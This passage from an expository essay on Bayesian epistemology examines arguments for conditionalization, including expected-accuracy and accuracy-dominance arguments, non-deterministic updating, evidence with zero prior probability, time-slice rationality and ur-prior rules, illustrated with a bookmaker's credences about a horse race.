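Suppose the bookmaker has now seen the wet track and, for whatever reason, her credence in a win is 0.40. Her expected loss from a credence of x is

0.40(1 − x)² + 0.60x² = 0.24 + (x − 0.40)².

Staying at 0.40 has an expected loss of 0.24, and moving to 0.60 has an expected loss of 0.28. In the morning these figures were the other way round. Strict propriety guarantees that every coherent agent expects her present credences to do best. The reasoning that supported the bookmaker's plan to adopt 0.60 in the morning therefore supports staying at 0.40 in the afternoon.

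The conclusion that she should actually post 60 cents requires a further premise, that an agent who had to plan to update by a certain rule must use that rule when the evidence arrives. Topey calls this premise Follow-Through, and Greaves and Wallace do not state it. It is not obvious, because by the afternoon her morning belief function is out of date. That function gives a credence of 0.50 to a dry track, and she can see that the track is wet.

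Two later arguments use the old belief function to choose the new one after the evidence has arrived, rather than relying on plans. In Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew's argument, the bookmaker calculates her expected loss over only the cases in which the track is wet. With her morning credences as weights, the expected loss for a new credence x is 0.30(1 − x)² + 0.20x², which is lowest at 0.60. Gallow keeps all the cases but treats every belief function as equally good in those the evidence rules out, and gets the same answer. Both arguments assume that she should still use her morning credences as weights, but an agent who has changed her mind about how the horse runs in the wet would use different ones.

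Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, sets out the most common argument from planning to updating. It assumes that the agent always knows in advance what she might learn, must plan a response to each possibility, and must carry out the plan. Philosophers have denied all three assumptions. Van Fraassen's voluntarism rejects the requirement to plan, and Pettigrew has denied that a rational agent must carry out her plan.

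Planning for accuracy can also lead an agent to strange plans when its beliefs affect the facts. In an example from Horowitz, a mother is choosing between a red salamander and a spotted one, and she likes you to be right. If you are confident that she will buy a particular one, she will buy it, and if you are undecided, she will toss a coin. A credence of 0.5 in red seems reasonable, but it will receive a penalty of 0.25 for inaccuracy. If you plan to be certain of red, you will receive no penalty, because she will buy the red one. Horowitz blames the practice of judging plans by the results of carrying them out.

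A person may also expect to fail at carrying out her plan. Miriam Schoenfield and Robert Steel argue that she should then choose the plan with the best results if she *makes* it, which may differ from the plan with the best results if she *follows* it. Topey argues that both tests always favor the same rule, because a rule is available to an agent only if she can reasonably be sure that she would succeed in following it, and in that case planning to follow it and following it have the same results. If Topey is right, any fault in Greaves and Wallace's argument lies in its idealized assumption that agents have no cognitive limitations and know it.

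### Scoring the whole day

In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), Pettigrew and Briggs try to defend conditionalization without appealing to expected accuracy, which always depends on somebody's credences. They score an agent's prior and her update plan as a pair, adding the inaccuracy of the prior to the inaccuracy of the belief function the plan leads her to adopt. One pair strongly dominates another if its total inaccuracy is lower however the world turns out. They prove that every pair whose plan is not to conditionalize on its prior is strongly dominated by a pair whose plan is to do so.

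The table uses the bookmaker who plans to post 40 cents on a wet track as an example. To keep the arithmetic short, it scores only three of her morning credences (in a win on a wet track, a loss on a wet track, and a dry track) and her afternoon credence in a win if the track is wet. It omits the score for her dry-track plan because that plan is the same in every row.

| Morning credences | Credence in a win after seeing a wet track | Loss if wet and horse wins | Loss if wet and horse loses | Loss if dry |
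|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.140 | 1.140 | 0.380 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.940 | 1.340 | 0.380 |

The second row has a lower loss than the first in every column, so the bookmaker can see in the morning that she should not combine her prior with her plan, however likely she thinks the horse is to win. She doesn't need to calculate an expected loss, so people who reject expected utility can also accept the argument. But the second row differs from the first in both its morning credences and its plan. If she keeps her morning credences and changes only the plan, she moves to the third row, which has a lower loss than the first if the horse wins and a higher loss if it loses.

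By the afternoon she can no longer change what she believed in the morning. If the track is wet, her remaining choice between 0.40 and 0.60 is a choice between the first and third rows, and neither row dominates the other. The argument therefore doesn't close the gap that Greaves and Wallace left.

Pettigrew and Briggs largely agree. They compare the agent to someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning and sells them to a friend at a small loss that afternoon. She would have more money if she had never bought them, so a different pair of choices dominates hers. But each choice seemed best to her when she made it, and changing one's mind is not irrational. They think their argument shows that a person's credences at the two times should fit together, but not that someone who began with 0.60 must end with it. A sceptic could reject even the weaker conclusion by denying that accuracy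 added up over time matters, and Pettigrew and Briggs say they do not know how to settle that dispute.

### Plans that permit more than one response

Subjectivists allow the bookmaker to start the day with almost any coherent belief function, but once she has one, they allow her only one response to learning that the track is wet. They accept this contrast because the same kinds of argument seem to support both positions. Pettigrew found that the standard arguments for allowing only one response all assume that an agent's plan should specify exactly one response to each piece of evidence, which he calls Deterministic Updating. Lewis and Teller's betting argument relies on this assumption, as do the two accuracy arguments and an older argument about which credences lead to the best decisions.

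Suppose the bookmaker plans to post either 50 or 70 cents on a wet track but doesn't settle which in advance. No Dutch book against her is possible, because her morning belief function is a weighted average of the functions she might adopt, each of which assigns credence 1 to what she will have learned. Reflection imposes the same averaging condition.

Such a plan can even include the 40 cents that conditionalization forbids. If she permits herself 0.40 or 0.70 on a wet track, her morning credence of 0.60 is still an average of the two, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Pettigrew proves that, without Deterministic Updating, the betting argument requires little of her actual response to the evidence beyond becoming certain of it.

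The accuracy arguments count against an open plan on one way of scoring it but not on another. If we score the plan to post either 50 or 70 cents by the average loss of its permitted responses, its expected loss on a wet track is 0.25 by her morning credences, compared with 0.24 for conditionalizing, which sets the price at 60 cents. But we could instead treat her response as one of the facts about the world. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to post each price, and that the horse's chance of winning is 70% if she posts 70 cents and 50% if she posts 50. Her expected loss is then 0.21 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, an average of 0.23, so leaving the decision open is better than settling on 60 cents.

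It is reasonable to think this if she tends to pick up on signs she could not have listed beforehand. Pettigrew concludes that conditionalization follows from the accuracy arguments only if everyone must use the averaging method, and he sees no argument that they must.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a later theorem of Pettigrew's about agents who do not plan a single response to each piece of evidence. Some other set of credences dominates such an agent's if and only if her prior is not an average of the belief functions she might adopt. Without Deterministic Updating, then, accuracy considerations support a form of Reflection. Conditionalization follows if we also assume that exactly one of her possible future belief functions is certain of each piece of evidence, and that each of these functions is certain of exactly one piece.

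### Evidence with no prior credence

Even if an agent plans exactly one response to each piece of evidence, her prior may not determine what each response should be. Suppose the bookmaker has credence 0 that the track is frozen. Her conditional credence in a win given a frozen track is then 0/0, which is undefined.

Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, showed that this case refutes part of Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem. They had claimed that if a plan is coherent and conditionalizing, no other plan is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. They count a plan as conditionalizing if P(A and E) always equals P(E) multiplied by the credence in A that the agent plans to have on learning E. When P(E) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever the agent plans. The bookmaker could therefore plan to become certain that the track is wet on learning that it is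 frozen, and still count as a conditionalizer. A plan to become certain that it is frozen is more accurate if the track is frozen and equally accurate otherwise.

Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring the agent to plan to be certain of whatever she learns. The bookmaker still has to decide how likely the horse is to win on a frozen track, and neither her prior nor the repaired theorem determines that probability. She could avoid the problem by giving a frozen track some tiny credence. But if she will learn the exact value of a continuous quantity, such as the horse's finishing time, she cannot give every possible value a positive credence.

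Taking a limit doesn't always settle the missing credences, because different limits can give different answers. Suppose someone picks a point at random on a globe, and you learn that it lies on a certain great circle through the poles. The probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/2 if you treat the circle as the limit of thin wedges between lines of longitude, because the wedges are widest at the equator, but 1/3 if you treat it as the limit of bands of constant width. The two limits correspond to two different sets of things you might have learned.

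Rescorla's Dutch book theorems for what he calls Kolmogorov Conditionalization deal with evidence of this kind. The rule uses Andrei Kolmogorov's theory, in which conditional probabilities depend on the whole set of possible answers to a question. But the theory does not fix the response to any single answer that has probability 0, because changing that response does not affect the averages that the theory constrains. An agent who wants a response ready for every contingency must therefore choose some conditional credences in addition to her prior, since these do not come from dividing one ordinary credence by another.

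An agent may also have an experience that her belief function did not cover. The philosopher Jason Konek considers an agent who could not have described her experience beforehand but can afterwards point to it and say "I learned *that*". She can then decide how likely she would have been to have the experience under each hypothesis, and update accordingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Konek has an accuracy argument for a particular way of doing this. He thereby defends something close to conditionalization for an agent who sets the relevant conditional credences only after the experience.

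### Past selves and other people

Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that what a person ought to believe at a given time never depends directly on what she believed at other times, and that her opinions about her own past or future beliefs should play the same role as her opinions about anyone else's. On this view, the bookmaker's morning credences have no more authority over her in the afternoon than a colleague's do. Her past beliefs can still matter indirectly, for example when she remembers them.

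Hedden's main argument uses puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a teletransporter in New York scans and destroys a woman's body, and exact duplicates of her appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Conditionalization relates a person's credences to her own earlier ones, so we would have to settle that dispute before we could say whether the original's credences constrain the duplicate in Los Angeles. Hedden thinks that what the duplicate should believe depends only on the evidence she has now.

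An updating rule could refer to psychological continuity instead of personal identity, but continuity comes in degrees, and Hedden doubts that anyone can write a rule that takes account of them. It is also unclear why continuity should affect what someone ought to believe, since it is usually not evidence about the question at hand.

The obvious objection is that people shouldn't change their minds at random. Hedden imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational in a way that physicists who disagree at a conference do not. Hedden replies that the physicists may disagree only because they have different evidence. If they had the same evidence, they should all believe the same thing, and Frank should likewise believe the same thing from one meal to the next, since his evidence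 hasn't changed.

This reply assumes that each body of evidence has one right response, much as Keynes thought, so a subjectivist cannot use it. If the evidence permits a credence of either 0.40 or 0.60 in a win, and past credences do not bind, then the bookmaker may post 60 cents at noon, 40 at one o'clock and 60 again at two. An opponent could profit from these changes, but he could also profit from two bookmakers who posted those prices at the same time, and nobody would call either of them irrational for that. To criticize the bookmaker, a subjectivist needs something that stays fixed through the afternoon, even if it isn't the bookmaker's earlier belief function.

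### A standing standard of evidence

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, surveys rules that supply this. An ur-prior is a function, U, that represents how a person should respond to any body of evidence. Her credence at any time should be

P(H) = U(H | all her present evidence).

As long as U stays the same and she only gains evidence, she will conditionalize. But if she makes a mistake, updating her current credences can give a different result from returning to U. Suppose the bookmaker learns at noon that the track is wet and mistakenly ends up with a credence of 0.40 in a win instead of 0.60, having scaled down her credence in every way the horse could win by the same factor. She then learns that the horse is sound. If she returns to U and conditionalizes on all her evidence, she reaches the correct credence of 0.80, but if she conditionalizes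 her noon credences on the new evidence, she reaches only 0.64 because they still contain the mistake.

The rule also allows for forgetting. If someone sees a coin land heads and later forgets the toss, her credence in heads returns to 0.5, because the result is no longer part of her evidence. Ordinary conditionalization would keep her certain of heads. Its defenders can reply that the intuition in favour of 0.5 assumes that only a person's present evidence or state of mind matters, an assumption that anyone who believes in genuine norms over time has already rejected. Meacham reports this argument, which he and Schwarz have both made.

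Philosophers disagree about what an ur-prior, U, is. On one reading, U is the person's first belief function, so she remains tied to her past, though to a more distant part of it. On another, U can be any function that bears the right relation to her credences and evidence over her whole life. On the reading Meacham finds most promising, U represents her evidential standards, meaning what she takes evidence to support. These standards must satisfy the other norms of rationality. One such norm might be that credences should match known chances. A person whose standards violate it would then correct the violation instead of carrying it forward. Levi's confirmational commitments are an earlier version of the same idea.

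U can change if it represents an agent's present standards, but not if it is her first belief function. Meacham describes a case in which one might want it to change. Two theories fit all the evidence, but one is simpler and the other is more unified. A scientist who has always put simplicity first gradually comes to think that unification matters more, so her credences in the theories change although her evidence does not. Conditionalization forbids this, but an ur-prior rule that refers to her present standards allows it. The woman who decided after the race that motivation mattered more than she had thought also changed her standard while keeping the same evidence.

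The rule constrains how an agent's credences relate to her standard at each moment, but not how the standard changes over time. Fickle Frank could therefore obey it while adopting a new standard at every meal. One could forbid all changes of standard, but subjectivists would then face Levi's objection to keeping one commitment for ever. Hedden avoids the objection by denying that anyone is free to choose a standard. Levi himself requires a good reason for changing a commitment, which would rule out Frank's changes.

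Accuracy does not settle the matter, because the result depends on which standard the woman uses. By the standard she held before the race, the keener runner is as likely to have won as the other, and moving from 0.5 to 0.7 raises her expected loss from 0.25 to 0.29. By her new standard, the move lowers it from 0.25 to 0.21. She could check both standards against past races where she knows who was keener and who won. That record may be a good reason to prefer one standard, but she will still have to decide how much a record of that length should count.
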